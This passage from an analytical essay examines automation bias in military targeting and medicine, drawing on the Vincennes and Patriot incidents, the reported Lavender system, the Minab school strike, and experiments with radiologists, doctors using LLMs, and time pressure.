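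The crew made two important mistakes. First, an operator who queried the aircraft's transponder picked up a military code and reported that it was an F-14 fighter. The airliner was not sending that code. The reply may have come from another plane, because the operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield and its range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. Second, a crew member later reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, when it was climbing. Three others agreed, perhaps because they had heard him say it.

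The captain had less than five minutes to decide, during a gun battle, and intelligence had warned of an attack around that weekend. Crowe thought the mistaken altitude reports were probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings. He also wrote that nobody in battle can double-check every piece of data. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to change the Aegis displays and test operators' psychological readiness for combat.

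The Vincennes case partly supports the argument that combat makes over-reliance worse. Pressure does seem to have reduced checking, but the crew failed to check information from colleagues rather than software. Pressure may lead people to accept whatever information reaches them first, whether it comes from software or a colleague. If so, the best remedy depends on which source is wrong. The Patriot crews needed more reason to doubt their display, while the Vincennes crew might have done better with a display that plainly showed the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended looking into such a display.

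### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

The most serious recent allegations concern two Israeli systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. In *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine in April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

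The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria and the military's own rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access it is hard to establish what part software played in any particular attack.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, it may describe something other than automation bias. Abraham reported that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's choices, found about 90% of them correct and then approved its wide use. The software scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and the army set the score needed to put someone on the list. A lower threshold produces more targets and more mistakes. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been there by mistake, even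 if every officer had followed orders exactly.

Jovchevski and colleagues similarly argue that if officers did not have enough time to verify targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful or malicious use of the software, not to automation bias. This distinction is sound when commanders allow officers 20 seconds. It is less clear when officers could take longer but choose not to, or when commanders set the pace because they themselves trust the software too much, in which case the over-reliance may lie with the people who approved the system.

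Shereshevsky worries that AI could enormously increase destruction even if officers checked every target carefully and made no mistakes. He imagines a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Armies often leave lawful targets alone, partly because they lack the capacity to attack them all, and software removes that limit. Rapid, AI-assisted bombing may therefore be as harmful as its critics say, but not because of the over-reliance they blame.

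### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Maven-assisted strikes on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed an estimated 150 to 175 people, including at least 123 children.

By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported military investigators' preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also drastically cut an office Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

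Accounts differ on the software's part in the strike. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven, according to Military Times. In July, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, as Erfan (2026) recounts in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault,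 according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts are partly compatible, since officials may have depended on software for work that analysts used to do and still have dismissed its warnings. But a person who ignores a machine's correct warning is not deferring to it. If CNN's sources are right, officials accepted output that helped them attack quickly and rejected output that would have slowed them down. That looks more like the effect of pressure to produce targets than a general tendency to believe computers.

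The evidence is still incomplete. The military opened a formal investigation in March, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the results. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Without them, the public does not know what the officers who approved the strike saw on their screens or how long they looked.

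### What accidents can prove

Like Endsley's aviation accidents, the military cases include only operations that went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often people accept bad advice. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In each case, a crew fired at the wrong aircraft. Incidents in which a crew doubted a false alarm and held fire are missing because nothing was shot down and no public inquiry followed.

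American units used the Patriot in 11 engagements in 2003, and two of these, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The commission rate, meaning the share of the software's mistakes that crews acted on, can't be calculated from these figures because they leave out wrong classifications on which nobody fired. If the software misclassified only those two aircraft, crews acted on 100% of its mistakes, which would suggest almost complete deference. If it misclassified 20 and crews held their fire on 18, they acted on 10%, which would suggest a good deal of caution.

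Without a comparison from outside combat, accidents in war also cannot show that war made people rely more on the machine. Hawley supplies a rough comparison that counts against the argument. He reports that errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from the script and crews met situations they had not practised. This suggests that unfamiliar situations and thin training can produce such errors without combat, although combat could still make them more common.

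An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order to ready the launchers, because he supposedly had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair. The clues that the track was false stand out to investigators in hindsight, but that night they were mixed with everything else on the screen.

Hawley's own explanation is less open to this objection because he had warned of the danger in advance. In a 1992 paper, he applied existing research on automation to air defence and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble with the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had "predicted everything". This is some of the best evidence that civilian findings can help anticipate military failures. But it is only one warning, remembered because it came true, and Hawley predicted a kind of failure rather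 than how often it would happen.

Bias is also hard to separate from obedience. A soldier who fires because the Army has told him to trust the display may be following a bad policy without being biased. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give operators time, contrary evidence and permission to disagree, then see whether they still followed wrong advice. The difference matters for prevention because an army can withdraw an order in a day but may need years to change a habit. The two can also reinforce each other, since soldiers whose orders discourage checking get little practice at it. After the Army told Patriot crews to question the system, some still made mistakes in tests. They may have kept the old habit, or they may have lacked the skill to know when the system was wrong.

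## Whether expertise protects against automation bias, with evidence from medicine

If some Patriot crews lacked the skill to know when their system was wrong, more skilled operators might be safer. Pilots and air traffic controllers made automation-bias errors despite their training, but those results show little about how much the training helped. Medicine offers better evidence because researchers there have compared beginners with specialists on the same cases. Like targeting analysts, doctors also search images for things that are rare and dangerous.

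### Right answers lost to bad advice

In a 2012 doctoral thesis, Kate Goddard reviewed 74 studies of people using decision support or other automation. Thirty came from healthcare and 26 from aviation, but only three from the military. She was particularly interested in "negative consultations", in which a doctor has the right answer, consults the software and changes to a wrong one. Four studies reported them in 6% to 11% of all cases.

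These figures look small partly because clinicians could only abandon a right answer if they had started with one. In one of the four studies, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards. They gave up a right answer in 7% of all cases, which is about a quarter of the answers they initially had right. They must have corrected a wrong answer in about 28% of cases, so the system helped far more often than it hurt. However, the comparison was uncontrolled, and some clinicians might have changed their answers without the software.

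Goddard also pooled four healthcare experiments that did have control groups. People made the wrong decision in 54% of cases when the computer was wrong and in 42% of the same kind of case without it, a 26% increase in risk (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Wrong advice therefore led them to make mistakes in about a fifth of the decisions they would otherwise have got right. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the equivalent figure for medical students shown false alerts was about three-fifths.

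Wrong advice has misled doctors outside experiments too. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Eight papers in Goddard's review dealt with experience, and their findings conflicted, partly because "experience" can mean experience with the task or with a particular machine. Task experience usually reduced over-reliance, though not always. Experience with a particular machine could increase it, as in a 2005 experiment in which familiarity made people monitor the machine less well. An analyst who has used the same targeting software for three years has both kinds of experience, which may have opposite effects on over-reliance.

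### The work of checking

The prescribing students showed automation bias with only one task to do. Jovchevski and colleagues report that a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the same in other medical work, such as reading scans for cancer. Bias in such tasks may depend on verification complexity, or how hard the advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as checking gets harder.

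A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but a doctor checking an AI's written diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that the software was supposed to spare them. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the explanation directly.

How much expertise helps should also depend on verification complexity. In the inequality pdL > c, an expert has a higher d, because she is more likely to recognise a mistake when she checks, and often a lower c, because checking takes her less time. She should be least prone to automation bias where her skill makes checking quick, and more prone where even an expert would have to redo the task from the start.

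### Radiologists and false marks

In the best-known experiment on whether experience protects against automation bias, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

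| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Their accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the suggestions were wrong rather than right, compared with 60 for the beginners, so experience removed almost two-fifths of the effect. But the radiologists never graded mammograms without suggestions. The fall therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, and nobody can tell from these results how much each contributed.

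Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial AI and included the missing comparison. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI made at least one false mark on half the scans.

Without the AI, the inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the places the AI would falsely mark. With the AI, they were certain in only 7. The specialists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. They resisted the wrong advice even though they looked at the AI's marks before the original images, whereas the cadets in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer first. This is the best evidence in medicine that expertise can protect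 people completely from one kind of wrong advice, but it comes from only three specialists. The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the AI, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reported a less dramatic result with X-rays. Wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted AI less.

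Bias may not be the only reason for following a false mark. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to order a follow-up for anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted the finding, because of the legal risk. An officer who fears having to explain why he overruled the software could behave the same way.

### Cancers the software misses

Expertise may help less with omission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. The task was part of the readers' regular job, although the researchers had included an unusually large number of AI mistakes.

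There is a similar hint from aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

The reason may again be the effort of checking. Experts can check a false mark by looking where it points, but to find what the software has missed they must search the whole image. Many radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed that the AI's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. Kim and colleagues included no scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm, so they did not test whether their specialists would catch such an error.

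### Doctors and chatbots

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

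Like the mammography experiment, this trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI. All the doctors had taken a course on AI, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. But medical training and the course were not enough to prevent the errors, even though consulting the AI was optional.

In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, which suggests that the doctors could not always tell good recommendations from bad ones without the extra information.

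Doctors may also fail to notice that they have been misled. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of difficult eye-disease cases in which clinicians became more confident after talking to an AI, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Other studies suggest the opposite. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through six complex cases, and access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores (76% with it, 74% without). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have ignored good answers or asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

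In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses, and cardiologists overseeing the AI usually caught them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help and notes written by doctors who did not. This suggests the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment from it.

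### Screening programmes and lost skill

The largest trial covered 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. If AI had made radiologists careless about the cancers it missed, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screenings, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Some radiologists may still have overlooked cancers because the AI did, but the AI's help at least made up for those misses.

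Relying on AI could also weaken the expertise that is supposed to protect against automation bias. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after, and it had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the fall.

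### Distrusting a machine and still following it

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. They sometimes saw an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, and sometimes the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their average performance, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

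The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect" and use "automation bias" for giving the AI too much weight. Their definition concerns weights rather than errors, so someone with automation neglect can still follow wrong advice. A simplified version of their model shows how:

new odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)ʷ

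A rational reader gives the AI's evidence a weight of w = 1, and a smaller w means that the reader neglects some of it. If an AI's positive result is nine times as likely when a disease is present as when it is absent, a radiologist with w = 0.5 multiplies her odds of disease by three (9^0.5) instead of nine. She diagnoses the disease whenever she puts its probability above 50%.

| Her own estimate | With full weight on the AI | With half weight | Her decision |
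|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61% | 35% | Rejects the AI's advice |
| 30% | 79% | 56% | Follows the AI's advice |

If the AI is right about the first patient and wrong about the second, she has rejected good advice and followed bad advice while underweighting the AI both times.

The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If the shadow of a rib looks like a tumour to the radiologist, it may have looked like one to the AI too, so their agreement is weak evidence of a tumour. For someone who has already considered the shadow, the AI's result might multiply the odds by only 1.5. The second patient's probability should then rise from 30% to 39%. The radiologist still raises it to 56%, which is too high, although it would be too low if the AI's opinion were independent.

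Agarwal and colleagues show that AI assistance would still be useful if people only gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but that it can become harmful when they ignore the fact that their own judgment and the AI's prediction draw on the same evidence. In their experiment, assistance helped when the AI's predictions were very confident and did harm when they were uncertain. An analyst judging a yellow box that an AI has drawn on a satellite image has the same problem.

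Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, showed 22 doctors videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Tissue samples had established the right answers. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor kept the wrong answer in 154 of 240 cases (64%). When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave it up in 20 of 70 cases (29%). The group therefore showed both algorithm aversion, in the first set of cases, and automation bias, in the second.

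The four experts kept their wrong answers more often than the other doctors did (72% vs. 62%), but gave up right answers about as often (28% vs. 29%). This fits a claim reported by Medical Economics that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. It also suggests that experts can be more stubborn without being better at judging when to change their answers, although the experts' 28% comes from only 18 cases.

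### Experts on realistic tasks

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) collected 37 studies of AI systems that help people analyse data in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Among the studies without a chatbot, only about a third tested people with expertise in the subject. They cite one study that found automation bias in experts and another that did not, both in settings where the AI recommended one option for the user to accept or reject.

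One study on each side is not enough to show that experts are less biased when they do realistic work. The survey gives a reason to expect this, since experts can often decide from the raw data and depend less on the AI's explanation. But Ziadeh and Knoche also criticize researchers for describing their tasks poorly and often leaving out the context of real work. Experts may do better in one study than in another because the task was easier.

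### What differs in targeting

Doctors and targeting analysts are both trained professionals whose mistakes can kill, and both look for rare things. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers, and that software flags 95% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles. It will flag 19 launchers and 49 other vehicles, so most of its alarms will be false even though it is fairly accurate. The specialists in the aneurysm study were good at rejecting this kind of false alarm.

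Doctors, however, have better chances to learn from their mistakes than military analysts do. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious patch was cancer, but an army may never find out who was in a building it destroyed. An analyst can therefore spend years in the job without gaining the judgement a radiologist would from the same amount of practice.

Even in medicine, a doctor's own experience with a system may not reveal that it performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, whereas the researchers could count the errors across many patients because hospitals had recorded what happened to them. Few armies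 could keep similar records of what happened to their targets.

Military analysts, unlike radiologists, also face an enemy who tries to deceive them. The enemy can build decoys that look like launchers to both the software and the analyst, who may then take the software's agreement as confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues found the same mistake with X-rays.

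## Time pressure, workload and the chance to check the machine

An expert can judge a machine's advice only if she has time to look at the evidence. Combat might just make people rely on machines more than they do in laboratories, in which case the older studies identified the right problem but underestimated it. People in combat might also learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, or have no chance to check an alarm at all. A remedy for over-reliance could then be useless or harmful.

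### Seconds in air defence, hours in target development

An air-defence crew may have about a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did when the Tornado approached. That leaves no time to request another image or question another unit. Believing the display may be the best choice, even if the display turns out to be wrong. The decisions that matter most come earlier, when people set the software's criteria, train the crew and write the rules for firing. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of THAAD, a US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles. It automates much of the work of gathering information, analysing it and choosing a response, but a person controls the launch.

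The engineer Mary Cummings argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for evidence against a computer's solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high degrees of automation in military command, where conditions change and no aid is perfectly reliable. Her advice is easier to follow when people have hours to decide than when a missile is a minute away and a crew without an automated recommendation may not respond in time.

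Target development means finding a possible target, establishing what it is and judging who else an attack might harm. It may take hours or longer, and analysts can order another image or find out who uses a building. How much time analysts have depends mostly on how many targets commanders want and how many people they assign to the work.

Suppose 20 reviewers have 24 hours to check 1,000 targets. If all 20 worked continuously, they would have about 29 minutes for each target. Nobody can work like that for long, and splitting the same 20 people into two shifts would cut the time to about 14 minutes.

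| Reviewers on duty | Targets to review | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 in 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 in 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 500 in a 4-hour peak | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 500 in a 4-hour peak | 5 minutes |

The 1,000 targets match the number that Maven helped to strike on the first day of the war with Iran, but the staffing is made up, and officers may have chosen many of the real targets long before the war. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 20 reviewers can finish 240 targets during the four-hour peak. The other 260 would take them more than four hours afterwards, and some of those targets would have moved by then, so the staff have to accept the delay or check less.

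At 20 seconds per target, the pace that one Israeli officer described, one person could approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours. A staff of 20 would not need to work that fast to approve the same number.

### A battlefield task with wrong advice

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested the effects of wrong advice in a simulated battle. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the simulation in detail. Participants worked under time pressure, using a map of enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. The display also had a separate window for communications.

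The researchers compared four aids. One listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with relevant facts, such as the distance between them, and left the participant to judge which was best. The other three recommended pairings. One ranked them all, another showed the top three, and the last showed only the top one. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

Correct recommendations made decisions more accurate and much faster, and the aid that showed only the best pairing improved accuracy most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list of facts. Wrong recommendations did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because participants had less reason to question the more reliable aid.

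Crocoll and Coury (1990) found a similar difference in an earlier air-defence task. An imperfect aid did more harm when it recommended how to identify a target than when it only reported the target's status.

Unlike the stuck-valve study, these experiments tested wrong advice from the aid itself. They support keeping people involved in choosing what to do. They also suggest that leaving the final choice to an officer is not enough, because even a ranked list of every option misled participants. A screen that ranks weapons from best to worst may mislead officers in the same way, even if it never recommends firing.

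The comparison is less helpful when the underlying information is wrong. If software labels a tractor as a launcher, an officer who weighs the options carefully will still base the decision on a false label. Everyone in the battlefield simulation worked under time pressure, so the results cannot show how much of the harm that pressure caused.

The simulation may also understate the first-failure effect. People tend to cope worse with a trusted machine's first failure than with later ones, because after it they know what can go wrong. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, a participant has about a one-in-nine chance of seeing ten correct recommendations in a row. The first failure therefore comes early, and most of the wrong advice in the experiment came after it. With a system that is right 99.9% of the time, an analyst has a 61% chance of seeing 500 correct recommendations in a row.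 Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment suggests that she may be less likely to notice a mistake after such a long wait.

### What deadlines do to checking

Under a deadline, people may look at less evidence before they decide, or they may stop looking because something else needs their attention. In the inequality pdL > c, a hurried check lowers d because it reveals fewer mistakes. The deadline also raises c, because time spent checking one target is not available for the next.

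People do not always attend to the most important task. In simulations of Tomahawk missile control, Cummings found that operators became fixated on instant messages and neglected the missiles. Soldiers in vehicles may face even more competition for their attention. An Army Research Laboratory experiment simulated a job in which the same person fires the gun with help from a target-recognition aid, controls robots and handles communications.

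To isolate the effect of a deadline, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied the time pressure on 316 people in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a clock counting down the 20-minute session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. They could go over the 60 seconds, but the numbers turned red.

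When the advice appeared with the puzzle, people without timers accepted 41% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations, and people with timers accepted 59%. When people had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, the increase with timers was smaller, from 36% to 44%. This is good evidence that time pressure can increase over-reliance. The second-best medicines complicate this conclusion, though, because participants could easily confirm that these were acceptable, and some may have sensibly settled for them to save time.

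The AI also helped more when time was short. Without it, participants' average score was 0.66 untimed and 0.51 timed. With advice shown at the start, the averages were 0.77 and 0.74, so the benefit of having the AI grew from 0.11 to 0.23 under time pressure. Removing the AI because hurried people relied on it too much would have made their decisions worse.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had the same people alternate between periods with and without timers. Over-reliance did not rise significantly, perhaps because people who had worked with a timer kept up the pace after it disappeared. Analysts who get used to approving recommendations quickly in the first days of a war might likewise continue to do so when they have more time, but a short session of puzzles is weak evidence for that.

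Results were more mixed for experts under a tighter deadline. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI that was very accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing.

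The specialists replaced a right answer with a wrong one after wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could easily be due to chance. Their average reliance on the AI did rise slightly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it completely.

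Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real clinic comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. The same is true of target development, so neither experiment reproduces the pressure of a backlog of 400 targets.

In other studies, people relied on machines less when time was short. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 seconds to search an X-ray of luggage, or 1.5 seconds under time pressure, with or without an automated aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as an example of reduced reliance. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, which reports the experiments, says that time pressure made decisions worse, and that the aid reduced this effect only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. People with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments in which Cao and colleagues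 gave people less time to reconsider an answer after seeing the AI's, which usually made them rely on the AI less.

Whether people see the machine's answer before or after forming their own view may explain much of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a first answer acts as an anchor, and that people with little time do not move far from it. On this account, a tighter deadline could have made the West Point cadets even less willing to follow the AI, since they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. The same deadline could make an analyst more likely to accept a yellow box that was on the screen before she looked. Combat would then reverse the effect in some jobs and change only its size in others.

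That makes it risky to treat the effect of time pressure as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust", and uses the effect to validate a new measure of reliance. The researchers gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. They reasoned that a valid measure should score the one-hour group higher. These deadlines are closer to those in target development than a ten-second countdown is. But because the study assumes the effect in order to test the measure, it cannot also provide independent evidence for the effect.

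High stakes and short deadlines put different kinds of pressure on people. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice than people under ordinary conditions. They were still less accurate overall and worse at knowing when to rely on the AI. Time pressure had a similar effect on accuracy and led people to rely on the advice more. High stakes may therefore make an officer slower without making her better at judging when to rely on the machine, and in combat she may not have the extra time.

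### When people stop believing alarms

Frequent false alarms can produce the opposite of over-reliance, with people responding more slowly or no longer responding at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Meyer (2004) distinguished "compliance", which is acting when an alarm sounds, from "reliance", which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. A single measure of trust would mix the two together. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

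False alarms mainly make operators less inclined to act on alarms, while missed events mainly make them less confident that silence means nothing is wrong. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that experiments by Dixon and Wickens (2006) tend to support this distinction. The same operator may therefore ignore a warning and fail to search for threats that the software has not flagged.

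Designers usually prefer false alarms to missed events, and this can be a sensible choice. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that might come too close. The display's alerts were right 75% of the time. In one experiment, it missed conflicts and raised false alarms equally often. In another, it raised four false alarms for every conflict it missed. The pilots in the second experiment complied less with the alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. With fewer missed conflicts to worry about, they could concentrate on the joystick while the display was silent. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) saw a slight tendency in the same direction, with controllers doing worse when the aid was prone to misses.

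About half of the aircraft in the pilots' task really were on a conflicting path. Military targets may be much rarer. Suppose that 1% of the objects in an area are true targets, and that software detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of everything else. The share of its flags that are correct is:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%

Among 10,000 objects, the software correctly flags 90 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 495 other objects. The outcome depends on how many of those false flags reviewers approve. The table assumes they always approve 90% of the correct flags.

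| False flags that reviewers approve | True targets approved | Other objects approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | 25 | 23% |
| 10% | 81 | 50 | 38% |
| 20% | 81 | 99 | 55% |

Even with a commission rate of 10%, far below the 65% in Skitka's flight task, more than a third of the approved strikes would hit the wrong target. If time pressure doubled the rate to 20%, more than half would. Real reviewers who saw that most flags were false would probably become more suspicious, and might then reject more of the true targets too.

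When targets are rare, reviewers also have less time for each flag. In the middle row, they approve 131 of 585 flags, so they would have to examine about 4,500 flags to approve 1,000 targets. The 29 minutes per target in the earlier example would shrink to about six minutes per flag.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an automated aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. The threshold is uncertain. The rough break-even points from the prescribing and flight experiments were 60% and 80%, and Wickens and Colcombe, citing the 2007 review, put the threshold at around 75%. They add that people may keep depending on an aid even when its reliability is below the threshold.

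The threshold has to vary because it depends on three things: how accurate people are alone (u), with right advice (a) and with wrong advice (b). The aid breaks even when its reliability is:

r = (u − b) ÷ (a − b)

A hypothetical analyst is right 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time with right advice and 45% of the time with wrong advice. Her threshold is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%. If time pressure lowers these figures to 65%, 90% and 30%, she is right less often when the advice is wrong, but her threshold falls to 35 ÷ 60, or 58%, because she is so much worse without help. Combat could therefore worsen automation bias and still strengthen the case for using the machine, as timers did in the puzzle experiment.

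A threshold for overall reliability is of little use in searches for rare targets. The software in the base-rate example classifies 95% of objects correctly, far above any of these thresholds, but 85% of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99% of objects correctly and find no targets. Commanders need to know how often the software's flags are wrong and how many targets it misses, in the place where they intend to use it.

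### Why mistakes are harder to notice in war

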